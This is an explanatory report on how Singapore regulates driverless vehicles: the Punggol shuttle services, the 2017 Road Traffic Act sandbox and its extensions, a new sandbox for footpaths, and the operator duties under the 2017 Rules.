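# Singapore's regulation of driverless vehicles: the sandbox, operating limits and design standards

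## Driverless vehicles in Singapore: the technology, the authorities and the services on the road

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a motor vehicle that can drive without a human controlling it. Singapore has had AVs on some public roads for about a decade, and since April 2026 the public has been able to book rides on self-driving shuttles in one housing town. The legal basis is a regulatory sandbox, a temporary set of powers in the Road Traffic Act 1961. Under it, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), the agency in charge of roads and public transport, can permit vehicles that the ordinary law does not provide for. The government aims to put a permanent AV law before Parliament in 2027.

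Most of the vehicles run in Punggol, a public-housing town in the north-east of the island. In late 2026, passengers there book a free seat online and walk to a marked pick-up point. Grab, one of the two operators, shows the shuttle's live position in its app. The shuttles are purple, have five to eight seats, and carry the label "Autonomous Shuttle" and an amber roof beacon that blinks while the vehicle is driving itself. On board, first-time Grab riders accept safety terms and scan a QR code.

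The vehicle also carries a safety operator, a member of staff who watches the system drive and takes over when needed. LTA's *Fact or Fiction* (2026), a quiz for the public, says that one will always be on board in Punggol. "Driverless" therefore describes what the vehicle was built to do, as rides in Punggol are still supervised.

### What the vehicle can do by itself

Regulators and companies classify automated vehicles using a scale from the engineering body SAE International, published as standard J3016. The scale is based on who drives and who has to step in when something goes wrong.

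| SAE level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human, perhaps with warnings or a moment of emergency help | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The human, with continuous help in either steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The human, who must watch the road while the car handles both steering and speed | A car that holds its lane and its distance on an expressway |
| 3 | The system, until it prompts the human to take over | A traffic-jam system that lets the driver look away from the road |
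| 4 | The system, within set conditions, with no human needed as a fallback | A shuttle that serves the streets of one town |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | A taxi that could accept any fare, on any road |

Singapore's planned Act would cover Level 4 and above, and the firms behind the Punggol shuttles develop Level 4 systems. A level describes a vehicle's design, so a Level 4 shuttle remains Level 4 even with a safety operator on board. The level does not measure how well the vehicle drives.

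From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that together drive the vehicle are called its automated driving system (ADS). LTA's guide *Autonomous Vehicles* describes a loop of sensing, planning and acting. When a shuttle approaches a pedestrian crossing, for example, its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect a person at the kerb. The software estimates whether that person is about to step out and selects a lower speed, and the control modules apply the brakes. The loop repeats many times a second. An error at any stage can cause a crash, such as when an ADS detects a pedestrian correctly but wrongly predicts her next movement.

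A Level 4 system is designed to drive safely only in certain places, weather and traffic conditions, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). If a shuttle's ODD covers mapped town streets in dry weather and light rain, it excludes expressways, as well as those same town streets in a tropical downpour. The developer defines the ODD, but LTA separately decides which roads and hours to allow and can set tighter limits.

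When part of the system fails, or the vehicle leaves its ODD, a Level 4 ADS has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If heavy rain degrades a shuttle's lidar signal, for example, the shuttle might put on its hazard lights, pull over to the kerb and stop. A minimal risk condition can still leave some danger, since a lorry could hit a shuttle that has stopped in a live lane just past a bend.

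### Who makes the rules and who runs the vehicles

Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2017 to create the sandbox. The Ministry of Transport (MOT) proposes such laws and makes the detailed rules under them. It is also drafting the permanent law, because the present framework is "designed with human drivers in mind, not AVs", according to its *Launch of Public Consultation on Singapore's Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

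LTA, a statutory board under the ministry, does the daily work of authorising, testing and supervising. The tests begin at CETRAN, a centre at Nanyang Technological University with a two-hectare track that reproduces Singapore's junctions, signs and traffic schemes. LTA and CETRAN wrote the assessments with advice from the Traffic Police.

LTA also plans public transport, promotes the Punggol shuttles and surveys their riders. For a pilot of autonomous buses, it was both the buyer and the examiner of the vehicles. An agency that wants a service to succeed and also judges whether it is safe enough is under some pressure to approve it. LTA called off that pilot in October 2026, which eases this concern a little but does not remove it.

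Grab, a ride-hailing company, runs Routes 1 and 3 in Punggol with an ADS from WeRide. ComfortDelGro, a Singapore taxi and bus group, runs Route 2 with one from Pony.ai. WeRide and Pony.ai are both Chinese technology firms. ComfortDelGro wants about 10 percent of its taxi-type fleet worldwide to be autonomous by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous shuttle rial service launched in Singapore* (2026).

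This pairing complicates regulation because a law written for human drivers makes one person at the wheel responsible for everything. Here, one company deals with passengers and trains the safety operators, and another wrote the driving software.

### From one-north to Punggol

Jeffrey Siow, the acting transport minister, says the government began planning and experimenting in 2013, while LTA says its testing began in 2014. In 2016 LTA made one-north, a research and business district in the south-west, a testbed for AVs on public roads. The government and the university founded CETRAN that year, and the test track followed in November 2017.

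After that, progress was slow and the new services were small. The local firm MooVita has run a campus shuttle at Ngee Ann Polytechnic since January 2023. A WeRide bus has carried guests around Resorts World Sentosa since April 2024, and a cleaning company began using two models of self-driving sweeper around Marina Bay that October. In March 2026 the opposition member Louis Chua complained in Parliament that Singapore was still in "the trial phase 12 years on" and asked the ministry for numerical targets.

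By then the Punggol project was under way. In September 2025, LTA had announced three fixed routes and a three-phase plan (*New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol*, 2025). In the first phase, the vehicles would pass a closed-track test and train on the roads without passengers. Residents would ride free in the second phase and pay in the third, with safety operators still on board.

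Grab took its first invited passengers on 12 January 2026 and opened its two routes to everyone on 1 April. Wong (2026) reported in *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol* that ComfortDelGro carried invited riders from April and admitted the public on 22 June. It started with only three stops, between the One Punggol community hub and Punggol Coast Mall.

LTA has delayed the third phase. Its *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026), published in March, scheduled paid service on Grab's routes to start in mid-2026, at a flat S$4 a ride. Under the plan in place by the end of July, described in LTA's *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026), the fixed routes stay free, and fares will start only with a new on-demand service, in which a Grab shuttle drives directly between any two of its existing stops. LTA said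 it made the change because almost 60% of the riders it surveyed preferred to choose where they got on and off.

In early November, the wider on-demand service was still due before the end of the year, according to Chen's *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (2026). But LTA had just told Grab to stop testing at certain junctions after a near miss with a child. AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026) described the free trial rides as still running. So more than a year after the launch, Punggol was in the second of its three phases.

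The fleet has also grown more slowly than the minister hoped. At the launch, Siow (2025) spoke of ten vehicles by the end of that year and perhaps 100 to 150 by the end of 2026 (*Speech by Mr Jeffrey Siow, Acting Minister for Transport*). In July 2026, Siow (2026) told Parliament that the whole country had about 20 on its roads (*Speech by Acting Minister for Transport Mr Jeffrey Siow*). Grab has since said that it will expand from 10 vehicles to 50, half of the minister's lower figure for the end of 2026 (CNA, *Grab to expand autonomous vehicle fleet from 10 to 50*, 2026).

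The autonomous public buses have not started running. LTA called for proposals in January 2025 and chose two ordinary bus services for the pilot, 400 in Marina Bay and 191 in one-north. In October 2025 it awarded a contract of about S$8.14 million to a consortium of MKX Technologies, the Beijing software firm Zhidao and the bus maker BYD (LTA, 2025). Six 16-seat buses were to run alongside manned ones for an initial three years from the second half of 2026, and LTA said it might add 14 more. In May 2026 LTA's public quiz still listed both services as due to start that year.

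On 12 October 2026 LTA dropped the plan. AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026) reports that the agency now wants to try narrower uses first, such as employee shuttles, because it considers public bus services "more complex". Testing may also have been behind schedule, as only one of the six buses had passed LTA's first closed-track test by October, according to Land Transport Guru, an enthusiasts' website.

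Passenger services may also spread through on-demand shuttles. AsiaOne's *Sentosa to begin on-demand autonomous shuttle service trial from 2027* (2026) reports that the agency running the resort island of Sentosa will pilot shared, bookable AVs with Tada Mobility from early 2027.

### Why the government wants them

The first official reason is the distance between people's homes and the nearest train station or bus stop, which planners call the first and last mile. Acting Minister for Transport Jeffrey Siow told Parliament in the March 2026 budget debate that a trip by public transport may take two to three times as long as the same trip by private transport, often from estates that have buses but no train (Siow, 2026, *Speech by Acting Minister for Transport Mr Jeffrey Siow*, Committee of Supply Debate). He wants to bring that down to between one and two times. In Punggol, LTA estimates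 that the shuttles save up to 15 minutes on some journeys.

More buses would also help, but Singapore is short of drivers, which is the second reason for using driverless vehicles. Siow said in the same speech that too few Singaporeans want to drive buses, at a starting salary of around S$3,600 a month including overtime, and that the country has reached its limit on recruiting foreign drivers. LTA adds that the workforce is ageing. Driverless vehicles could keep routes with few passengers in service and could run at night.

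The shuttles do not currently ease the shortage. Each one carries a safety operator and has at most eight seats, so it uses more staff time per seat than a full-sized bus. The shuttles would save staff time only if LTA let them run without an operator on board and one person could supervise several of them remotely. The shortage is also worst for buses, where the technology is least advanced. Siow acknowledged in March that autonomous buses were developing more slowly than autonomous cars, and seven months later LTA took its buses off the two routes.

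Taxi and private-hire drivers have the opposite fear, that the technology will work and take their jobs. Siow replied in July that Singapore has more than 70,000 such drivers, while all the AVs in the world would total only around 7,000. That is a fair answer for the next few years but a weaker one for a driver with twenty years left to work. Siow said only that many human drivers would still be needed in ten years.

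The third reason is safety, which officials cite cautiously. LTA's guide says that AVs "can contribute to safer roads". At the Punggol launch, Siow said that AVs do not, for example, speed or drive drunk, and that in almost all AV accidents so far in the United States and China, a human driver had run into the AV. He added that "these are statistics from abroad". He was right to add this, because both countries drive on the right while Singapore drives on the left, and a good record in one city is weak evidence of how well an ADS will handle another city's junctions, rainstorms and pedestrians.

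Local evidence of a driverless vehicle's safety is hard to get before it drives on public roads. A test track covers only the situations its examiners thought of, and may miss the dangerous ones. Serious crashes are rare for each kilometre driven, so a fleet of 20 vehicles could run for years without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. In LTA's July survey, 99% of around 900 riders said they had felt safe, but they were judging how a short trip felt with a safety operator on board, ready to take control. LTA therefore has to decide how to admit vehicles whose safety can be fully shown only on public roads, where other people are exposed to the risk.

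## The regulatory sandbox: exempting driverless vehicles from law written for drivers

Singapore's traffic law places its duties on the driver, and its rules on vehicle construction assume that there is one. A driverless shuttle would break some of these rules on a public road, so it must be exempted from them before LTA can weigh the risk of running it there. Since 2014 the government has exempted selected vehicles, at first for a single trial and from 2017 through a sandbox.

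### Exemption, licence and sandbox

A licence is permission granted under the ordinary law. Anyone who passes the driving tests can hold a driving licence, but must still follow all the rules of the road. An exemption releases a person or vehicle from a rule that would otherwise apply. If the law requires every vehicle to have a rear-view mirror, an exemption lets one particular vehicle run without it, usually on conditions, while the rule still applies to all others.

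A sandbox groups exemptions under one temporary regime, so the regulator can limit them and collect evidence while the government decides what the permanent law should be. The Punggol operators need LTA's authorisation. LTA grants this on conditions and can withdraw it, much like a licence. The operators also need exemptions, because a driverless shuttle cannot comply with rules about drivers, however carefully it drives. Unlike a driving licence, both the authorisation and the exemptions rest on the sandbox powers, so they would lapse if Parliament let those powers expire.

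### The duties of a human driver

When Ng Chee Meng, then second minister for transport, brought the sandbox bill to Parliament, he said the existing Act "assumes a human driver to be in control of the vehicle", watching the surroundings and making the driving decisions (*Opening Speech by Second Minister for Transport Ng Chee Meng*, 2017). But in an AV, computer systems do both.

Some of the Act's provisions concern people directly. Part 2 requires drivers to hold a driving licence. The Act also makes it an offence for a person to drive recklessly or dangerously, or to fail to stop and report an accident, and Ng's bill toughened the penalties for both.

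Other provisions concern the vehicle. Section 5 of Singapore Statutes Online's *Road Traffic Act 1961* (1961), the government's official text, makes it unlawful to use a vehicle that does not comply with the rules on construction, weight and equipment. Section 6 lets LTA write those rules, and it refers to human drivers throughout. LTA may prescribe how many people drive or attend a vehicle and how they must behave. It may also require devices that alert the driver to vehicles approaching from behind. A shuttle that detects such vehicles with lidar may not need a mirror, but running it without one could still be an offence.

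Deleting these duties would leave gaps. The duty to stop and report a crash protects people who are hurt, and they need it just as much when nobody was driving. In the 2017 debate, opposition member Dennis Tan asked how the other motorist would get the owner's details from an empty car, how the owner would learn of the crash, and how a court should decide whether a driverless car had kept a proper lookout (Workers' Party, 2017). A workable law therefore has to give someone else many of the duties it lifts from the driver.

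### The NAVIA order of 2014

The government earlier wrote exemption orders for individual trials. In January 2014 the transport minister used a general power in section 142 of the Act to exempt the NAVIA, a prototype driverless shuttle from the French firm Induct. *Road Traffic (INDUCT-NTU NAVIA Trial) (Exemption) Order 2014*, a summary on the legal website Legal Wires, sets out the terms.

The order exempted certain NAVIA vehicles from Part I of the Act, which contains the rules on registration, construction and equipment, and from sections 90 and 91 and a list of subsidiary rules. The exemption covered only vehicles that Induct's Asian company or Nanyang Technological University was using for testing and development, and it applied only within a specified area from 1 February 2014 to 31 January 2016.

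The conditions allowed no more than two of the vehicles on those roads at once and required insurance against death and bodily injury at all times. Each vehicle had to carry a person trained by Induct who held an ordinary Class 3 driving licence. A second trained person had to escort it, on foot or in another vehicle, with a wireless remote control. One or the other had to be able to override the system easily by hand. Induct or the university also had to manage the traffic around the trial, and LTA could demand further measures by written notice.

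This method works well for a single trial because anyone who reads the order knows which vehicle is exempt, where and until when. But a second manufacturer, another district or an extra year would each need a new order or an amendment, and the ministry would have to go through the list of rules again.

By October 2016, the start-up nuTonomy was testing self-driving cars in one-north. That month one of the cars, with two engineers in charge, hit a lorry while changing lanes. Tan told Parliament that the government's bill "seems to have come a little late".

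### The 2017 amendment, section by section

Parliament passed the bill on 7 February 2017. The sandbox opened on 24 August, when the detailed rules took effect. These rules are set out in Singapore Statutes Online's *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* (2017), called the 2017 Rules here.

The amendment defines an autonomous motor vehicle as one whose system enables it to run without active physical control or monitoring by a human operator. The car magazine Torque reported at the time that the law now recognised that a motor vehicle need not have a human driver. Because of the word "enables", the definition, like the SAE levels, depends on what the system can do, so a Punggol shuttle still counts as autonomous when a person supervises it.

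Ng told Parliament that the definition covers SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5, but not cruise control or assisted parking. The permanent Act planned to succeed the sandbox would start at Level 4, so it would not cover the Level 3 cars that the sandbox does.

Section 6C is the core. It lets the transport minister make rules for two kinds of AV use, approved trials and approved special uses, "despite section 5". The rules may:

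- limit how long a trial or use lasts and in what weather it may run, while LTA attaches further conditions to each authorisation;
- prescribe equipment, including recorders for sensor data and video, and an alert that lets a person take manual control at once when the system fails;
- make the operator keep records and hand data to LTA;
- require liability insurance, or else a security deposit with LTA;
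- make the operator publish the area, the dates and the names of those taking part before it starts;
- let LTA suspend or cancel an authorisation, either for a breach or because LTA thinks that the trial is no longer in the public interest;
- punish a breach with a fine of up to S$10,000.

Under section 6C, the minister may include any item on that list in the rules but does not have to. The minister must, however, take reasonable steps to keep commercially sensitive information confidential when a firm asks, and must present the rules to Parliament after they are published in the Gazette, the official journal.

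Under section 6D, the rules can exempt the operator, the people taking part and the vehicle from specified provisions of the Road Traffic Act. They can also apply a provision in modified form. For instance, a rule could address Tan's worry about the empty car by moving the duty to report a crash from the driver to the company. For provisions that belong to another minister, such as those on driving licences, the transport minister must consult the minister in charge of law and order but does not need that minister's agreement.

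An exemption can carry conditions, and it does not protect an operator while the operator is breaking them. Suppose a shuttle lacks equipment that section 5 would normally require, and its exemption depends on a working video recorder. If the operator runs the shuttle for a week with a broken recorder, prosecutors can charge the operator under section 5 for that week. The maximum fine for a first offence is S$5,000. That is a small sum for a large company, and the threat of losing its authorisation probably matters much more.

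Under section 6E, anyone who without a reasonable excuse hinders a trial or interferes with the vehicle's equipment faces a fine of up to S$5,000. They have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that their actions would have that effect.

Section 5 gives LTA an older power to authorise special vehicles for tests and trials by a notice in the Gazette. A small change to the section in 2017 stopped LTA from using that power for AVs.

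Ordinary law still applies outside the exemptions. The minister can waive provisions of the Road Traffic Act and its rules, and of four other Acts, which cover bus services, compulsory motor insurance, taxis and ride-hailing, and the Public Transport Council. This power does not extend to the general criminal law, and section 6E expressly preserves the Computer Misuse Act. These sections also preserve an injured pedestrian's right to sue for negligence, but they do not specify whom to sue.

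Khor (2021), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Transport*, told Parliament that the safety drivers on board trial vehicles bear the same responsibility for safe driving as the drivers of ordinary vehicles. While a safety driver is on board, a driver's existing legal duties can still apply to a person. The exemptions will matter most when vehicles operate without a safety driver.

### The case for temporary rules

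Ng called the government's approach a "balanced, light-touch regulatory stance". He argued that Singapore, which is short of land and workers, should not hold the technology back "as some cities have done", but also had to protect passengers and other road users. He wanted ministerial rules because the government could adjust them more quickly than an Act as the technology developed. According to Gulf Times' *Self driving vehicle trials allowed on Singapore roads*, Ng said the trials would get harder in stages, with vehicles moving into complex environments once they had shown high competency. He limited the sandbox to five years, after which the ministry would consider permanent legislation or ask Parliament for more time.

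Written out as an argument, with a premise about evidence that Ng left unspoken, the case is roughly this:

1. Driverless technology changes faster than Parliament can rewrite statutes.
2. Some of the evidence about safety can come only from use on real roads.
3. Limits on place, time and numbers keep the risk of that use small.
4. So the best law for now is a temporary one that ministers can adjust quickly.

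Later events have weakened the claim about speed. Ng himself expected widespread use to be ten or perhaps fifteen years away. Four years later Khor still called fully autonomous transport "a long-term aspiration", and the country's fleet is still small. Parliament can also pass laws quickly when the government wants it to. The bill that extended the sandbox in 2026 passed 29 days after its first reading.

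A better reason for delaying a detailed Act was that nobody knew in 2017 whether the first real service would use taxis, buses or eight-seat shuttles, or who would supervise the vehicles and from where. Legislators would have had to guess. This uncertainty supports flexible rules, but less so with each year of experience.

Evidence from the road is needed, but test drives provide it only if somebody collects and studies the data. Section 6C rightly lets the minister demand sensor data and video for LTA. It does not require LTA to publish what it learns, and the duty to protect commercial secrets discourages publication. LTA may learn a great deal that Punggol's residents and outside engineers never see. The case for the sandbox would be stronger if the law required LTA to share its findings, because the public bears the risk of the driving that produces them.

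Limiting the number of vehicles reduces the total harm, so a bad automated driving system (ADS) does little damage before somebody notices. If an ADS causes *r* injury crashes per kilometre, and *n* vehicles each drive *d* kilometres a year, the expected number of crashes a year is *n* × *d* × *r*. At a hypothetical rate of one injury crash per million kilometres, with each vehicle driving 30,000 kilometres a year, two vehicles would cause 0.06 crashes a year, 20 would cause 0.6, and 150 would cause 4.5.

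But a small fleet does not reduce *r*. A child who crosses in front of a shuttle faces the same danger at that moment whether the country has two shuttles or 150. Only safer vehicles, lower speeds, easier roads or an alert safety operator can protect her. If all the shuttles run in one town, that town's residents carry nearly all the risk.

The NAVIA order set a legal maximum of two vehicles, but sections 6C to 6E set no maximum for vehicles or for kilometres of road. Whether the risk stays small therefore depends on how LTA and the ministry use their powers to set limits.

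Even if all three premises are true, they support flexible rules more than temporary ones. Parliament could have passed a permanent Act that left the technical detail to ministers. It already lets LTA regulate brakes, lights and tyres by rules under section 6, with no expiry date. An expiry date adds a day by which ministers have to come back to Parliament and explain themselves. This seems to me the best thing about the sandbox, though its value depends on how hard Parliament questions them.

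### Consent, discretion and delay

Passengers choose to ride in a driverless shuttle, but the pedestrians, cyclists and motorists around it take part in the test without choosing to. Under section 6C, they receive notice of where and when the vehicles will run, but they are not asked to agree. If they stand in a shuttle's way in protest, they may commit an offence under section 6E.

*New rules for autonomous vehicles in Singapore, but tough questions await* (Siew, 2017) describes a case in which children suddenly run into the road and a driver must either hit them or swerve into an oncoming truck. A human would act on instinct, whereas a manufacturer can decide in advance what the vehicle will do. Such dilemmas must be very rare, and a vehicle's ordinary braking will matter far more to most pedestrians. Still, someone else has decided how the vehicle will treat pedestrians, and sections 6C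 to 6E give them no say in that decision.

A defender of the sandbox can reply that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learner drivers either. The comparison is only partly apt. Learners are a familiar risk with a long record, and nearly every driver was once a learner, so most people who bear the risk have also imposed it. Neither is true of a new ADS. A stronger reply is that Parliament consented on everyone's behalf when it voted for the sandbox in 2017 and for each extension. But the value of that consent depends on what members knew when they voted. Tan complained in 2017 that they had no draft rules to study, though he supported the bill.

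The minister has broad powers. The minister writes the rules, decides which provisions of five Acts to lift, and can amend or revoke the rules without giving anyone a hearing. An operator that loses its authorisation can appeal to the same minister, whose decision is final. Section 6C does not mention an appeal for a resident who thinks LTA should have stopped a trial. The minister has to present the rules to Parliament, but the section does not require a vote before they take effect.

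The powers cover only AVs, apply only to the listed Acts, and expire. These limits were probably enough for a trial of a few prototypes, but they are less satisfactory now that the public rides in the vehicles.

In March 2026, Louis Chua complained that Singapore's trials were small compared with the fleets of Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which had around 2,500 vehicles, and Pony.ai, which was aiming for more than 3,000 that year. He added that Dubai aims to make a quarter of all its transport autonomous by 2030. He asked for legislation that "promotes and does not inhibit" the use of autonomous vehicles.

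The sandbox's expiry date is a more likely cause of the delay than its exemptions. Nothing in sections 6C to 6E would have stopped LTA from authorising a fleet of a thousand vehicles. But the autonomous bus pilot that LTA has since dropped would have run into 2029, and the sandbox was then due to close in August 2027. Any company considering buying a fleet would notice the same mismatch. A permanent law would help with Chua's complaint and could also replace some of the minister's discretion with fixed rules.

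### From 2022 to 2028

According to LTA's *Amendments to the RTA*, the original sandbox ran for five years, from August 2017 to August 2022. In May 2021 the government asked for another five years. Khor said the extra time would let companies keep developing and testing the technology, and would support large pilots of autonomous buses and shuttles in Punggol, Tengah and the Jurong Innovation District by the mid-2020s. Parliament agreed and changed section 6C's end date to 24 August 2027.

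The government introduced the Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill on 8 September 2026. Most of the Bill concerns other matters, such as deregistered cars and electric bicycle batteries. The Ministry of Transport's *First Reading of Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026) says that the Bill extends the road sandbox to 31 December 2028, so that existing services "can continue undisrupted" until broader legislation takes over. The sandbox was originally meant to last five years, and with this extension it will have lasted more than eleven.

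Parliament passed the bill unanimously on 7 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore moves to crack down on illegal ride-hailing, non-compliant mobility devices* (2026). Under clause 1 of the Parliament of Singapore's *Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026), the law takes effect on a date the minister announces in the Gazette. Baey Yam Keng, the minister of state for transport, gave Parliament dates for some of the non-AV provisions, including the second quarter of 2027 for the battery rules. It is unclear whether the AV provisions had taken effect by early December 2026.

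This makes no difference yet for vehicles on roads, because the existing powers last until August 2027. The minister only has to bring the extension into force before then. The starting date matters more for vehicles on footpaths, since their sandbox is new.

### A second sandbox, for public paths

Singapore regulates footpaths and cycling paths under a separate law, the Active Mobility Act 2017. LTA explains that the Act treats autonomous vehicles and mobile robots as motor vehicles, which may not use public paths. Anyone who wants to run one there has to apply for an exemption order, which the transport minister grants with conditions. A robot sweeper cleaning a promenade has therefore needed the same kind of one-off permission as the NAVIA.

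The No. 2 Bill adds sections 23M to 23P to the Active Mobility Act, creating a sandbox for paths modelled on the one for roads. The sandbox lasts until 30 September 2031. LTA will be able to authorise trials and special uses under standing regulations, without a separate exemption order for each.

The bill also adds the approved testbed, which the road sandbox lacks. This is an area of public land where the public authority that manages it can deploy AVs on the paths or let others do so. One approval could then cover several companies' AVs, with the authority answerable to LTA for all of them. The bill is also more explicit than the road sandbox about duties. Regulations can require a register of every vehicle and operator, and a system to monitor whether each vehicle keeps to its conditions.

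Another addition goes further by letting the minister prescribe types of AV that people can use on public paths outside any trial, special use or testbed, as long as they meet set conditions. A low-speed sweeper with a good record might qualify, and its owner would then need no individual authorisation. This comes close to ordinary regulation, although the law is still labelled temporary.

| | NAVIA order (2014) | Road sandbox (2017) | Public-path sandbox (2026 Bill) |
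|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | One firm's prototype | Any AV in an authorised trial or use | The same, plus AVs in testbeds and types the minister prescribes |
| Maximum number | Two at a time | None in the Act | None in the Bill |
| Cover for victims | Insurance for death and injury | Insurance that includes property damage, or a deposit | Insurance that includes property damage, for trials, special uses and testbeds |
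| End date | 31 January 2016 | 31 December 2028, once the extension is in force | 30 September 2031 |

A sweeper is slower than a shuttle, but it works among pedestrians, with no kerb to separate it from them. The ministry wants the new sandbox to give companies operating experience and help the government refine its rules. Ministers had much the same hopes for the road sandbox nine years earlier.

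### How long a temporary law can last

The road sandbox has an end date that Parliament can move, but it is already close to permanent law because the government would now find it hard to let the sandbox lapse. A lapse in 2022 would have done little more than end some trials. In 2027 it would take away a shuttle service that Punggol's residents use, and the companies that run it would lose their investment.

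The official reasons for extending the sandbox have also changed. In 2021 Khor argued mainly that developers needed more time to test. In 2026 the ministry wanted to avoid disrupting existing services. That is a sensible reason for a short extension until a new Act takes over, but it would equally justify any later extension, because there will always be services to protect.

Yeo Wan Ling, a labour member of Parliament whose constituency is in Punggol, raised a similar question in the October debate. AsiaOne's *Will there still be enough trips for our drivers?* (2026) reports that she asked when the government would consider AVs to have moved from experimentation to something that could affect the existing market. She was concerned about the income of taxi and private-hire drivers. *Autonomous vehicles in Singapore* (2026), by the national trade union body NTUC, reports that she also asked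 for a roadmap setting out the stages of the rollout and the conditions for moving from one to the next. Baey replied that he expected no immediate effect on drivers' livelihoods.

Her idea would work for safety as well as jobs. Sections 6C to 6E set an end date for the experiment but do not require the government to find out anything by then. If the 2017 law had required, for example, a public report on distance driven, crashes and takeovers by safety operators before any extension, Parliament would have had firmer evidence when it voted in 2021 and 2026.

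The government still aims to introduce the permanent AV law in 2027, as Baey confirmed in Berita Harian's *Pemerintah sasar perkenal undang-undang kenderaan berautonomi pada 2027* (2026). Parliament then has to pass it, and the ministry has to write the rules under it and move existing operators to the new system before the end of 2028. The much simpler amendment of 2017 took six and a half months from its passage to the opening of the sandbox. NTUC reports that Waymo plans to launch fully driverless ride-hailing in Singapore in 2028. If the new law is delayed by a year, the government may have to ask for a third extension when robotaxis are already on the road.

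## Authorisation and the operator's duties under the 2017 Rules

The sandbox powers let the transport minister make rules, but do not themselves authorise any vehicle. The minister used them to make the 2017 Rules, whose 21 short provisions are on Singapore Statutes Online. Rule 4 bans anyone from testing or using an AV on a road without LTA's authorisation, but only while the autonomous system is active. A firm can therefore have a licensed driver drive its vehicle manually around Punggol, for instance to map the streets, under ordinary traffic law.

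LTA grants each authorisation to a "specified person", who can be a company. The specified person carries every operating duty in the Rules.

### Making an application

Any person or company may apply, and the first step is to choose the specified person, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's guide for applicants, *Singapore's autonomous vehicle vision takes shape* (2025). The choice matters when two firms share the work, as Grab and its software supplier WeRide do in Punggol. After a near miss in November 2026, LTA gave its orders to Grab, so Grab is presumably the specified person on its routes. If so, Grab has to make sure that WeRide's software works properly and can be fined if it does not. The Rules place no duty on WeRide, which is best able to fix a fault in the code. Grab can protect itself by contract, but LTA has to act through Grab.

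For a trial, rule 5 lists what LTA may ask for:

- the objectives of the trial and an outline of how it will run;
- the type and number of vehicles, with details of each;
- the autonomous system in each vehicle, and any modifications to the vehicle;
- documents stating that the vehicle and system are safe for the intended use.

The rule does not require an independent author for the safety documents, so they can come from the developer.

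Rule 7 lets LTA grant or refuse the authorisation "after considering" the application. It sets no safety threshold and no deadline for a decision. LTA does not have to give reasons for refusing, and the Rules provide no appeal against a refusal.

LTA's website provides some of the missing detail. LTA asks applicants to propose an exact trial area and then puts each vehicle on one of two assessment tracks. The "deployable" track can lead to running without an operator on board. It requires a viable use case and a strong record of similar use with several vehicles over at least a year. Newer systems go on the "developmental" track and keep an operator on board.

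Every vehicle also has to pass a closed-track test. Niels de Boer of CETRAN, the test centre, described its tests in 2024 slides as supporting the issue of authorisations, but according to LTA's website, the vehicle is approved for trial before the first test. The order makes little difference to other road users if the vehicle passes before it drives itself in public. That has been LTA's policy since at least 2018, when it announced the requirement in *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* (2018). But the Rules do not require any test before authorisation. They only let LTA order one afterwards, or when an operator asks to change the conditions of its authorisation.

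### Approved trials and approved special uses

An approved trial is a trial of an AV or AV technology on a road. An approved special use is the use of an AV on a road. Both need LTA's authorisation, but the Rules do not define "trial" or explain what makes a use "special".

The two differ mainly in the application. Under Rule 6, on special uses, the application covers how the applicant intends to use the vehicles instead of the objectives. The rule does not list the number of vehicles as required information, although LTA can ask for any information it needs. From then on the Rules treat the two alike, with the same fee, duties and fines.

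The Punggol shuttles show how blurred the line is between a trial and a special use. In everyday language, a trial is meant to find something out, and a bus that people pay to ride is in use. LTA made a similar distinction when it planned a "trial phase" of free rides followed by a "commercial passenger service". Fares were due to start with Grab's on-demand service in the last quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026). Under the everyday distinction, the shuttles would need authorisation for a special use from the first paid ride.

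Rule 9 lets LTA ban passengers, or carriage for payment, under either kind of authorisation, which implies that a trial may include both unless LTA bans them. Wong (2026), in *Singapore AVs log 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, writes that LTA's first quarterly report on AVs counts passenger services among vehicles undergoing "sandbox testing". It is unclear which kind of authorisation the Punggol operators hold.

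Pedestrians get the same protection regardless of the label. However, an operator that charges passengers may also be subject to the Acts on ride-hailing, bus services and public transport fares, because the Rules contain no exemption from them. It must comply with whichever of these Acts applies or get an exemption outside the Rules.

### The conditions LTA can attach

Under rule 9, LTA may impose any conditions it thinks fit. The rule's examples are a geographical area, a list of people who may take part, a ban on passengers, and a "qualified safety driver" in the vehicle or a "qualified safety operator" monitoring it. LTA can set different conditions for different vehicles in the same trial.

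Every item on that list is optional. When Ng presented the sandbox bill in 2017, he told Parliament that the rules could "place time and space limits on these trials". The 2017 Rules contain no such limits and leave them to LTA. LTA's *Autonomous Vehicle Testbed to be Expanded to Western Singapore* (2019) said that all AVs must have a qualified safety driver ready to take over. That was LTA's policy at the time, but the Rules do not require anyone to supervise the vehicle or define "qualified".

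LTA could therefore authorise a shuttle with nobody on board without changing the Rules. De Boer's slides confirm that the sandbox was meant to allow this once the risks "have been mitigated". The flexibility makes sense because a slow road sweeper and a passenger shuttle need different supervision. But it also makes the main protection against a software error depend on a decision that LTA makes without a vote in Parliament or public notice.

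### What the specified person must do

Before the vehicles start, the specified person must have liability insurance covering death, injury and property damage, from an insurer lawfully doing business in Singapore, and must keep it in force throughout. The Rules set no minimum cover. If a firm cannot get insurance despite reasonable efforts, LTA may instead accept a deposit of at least S$1.5 million, which it can use to pay court awards and agreed settlements. If LTA draws on the deposit, the firm has 14 days to top it up, unless LTA allows longer. HSF Kramer notes that Allianz has insured a fully driverless service in Singapore, so few firms should need the deposit.

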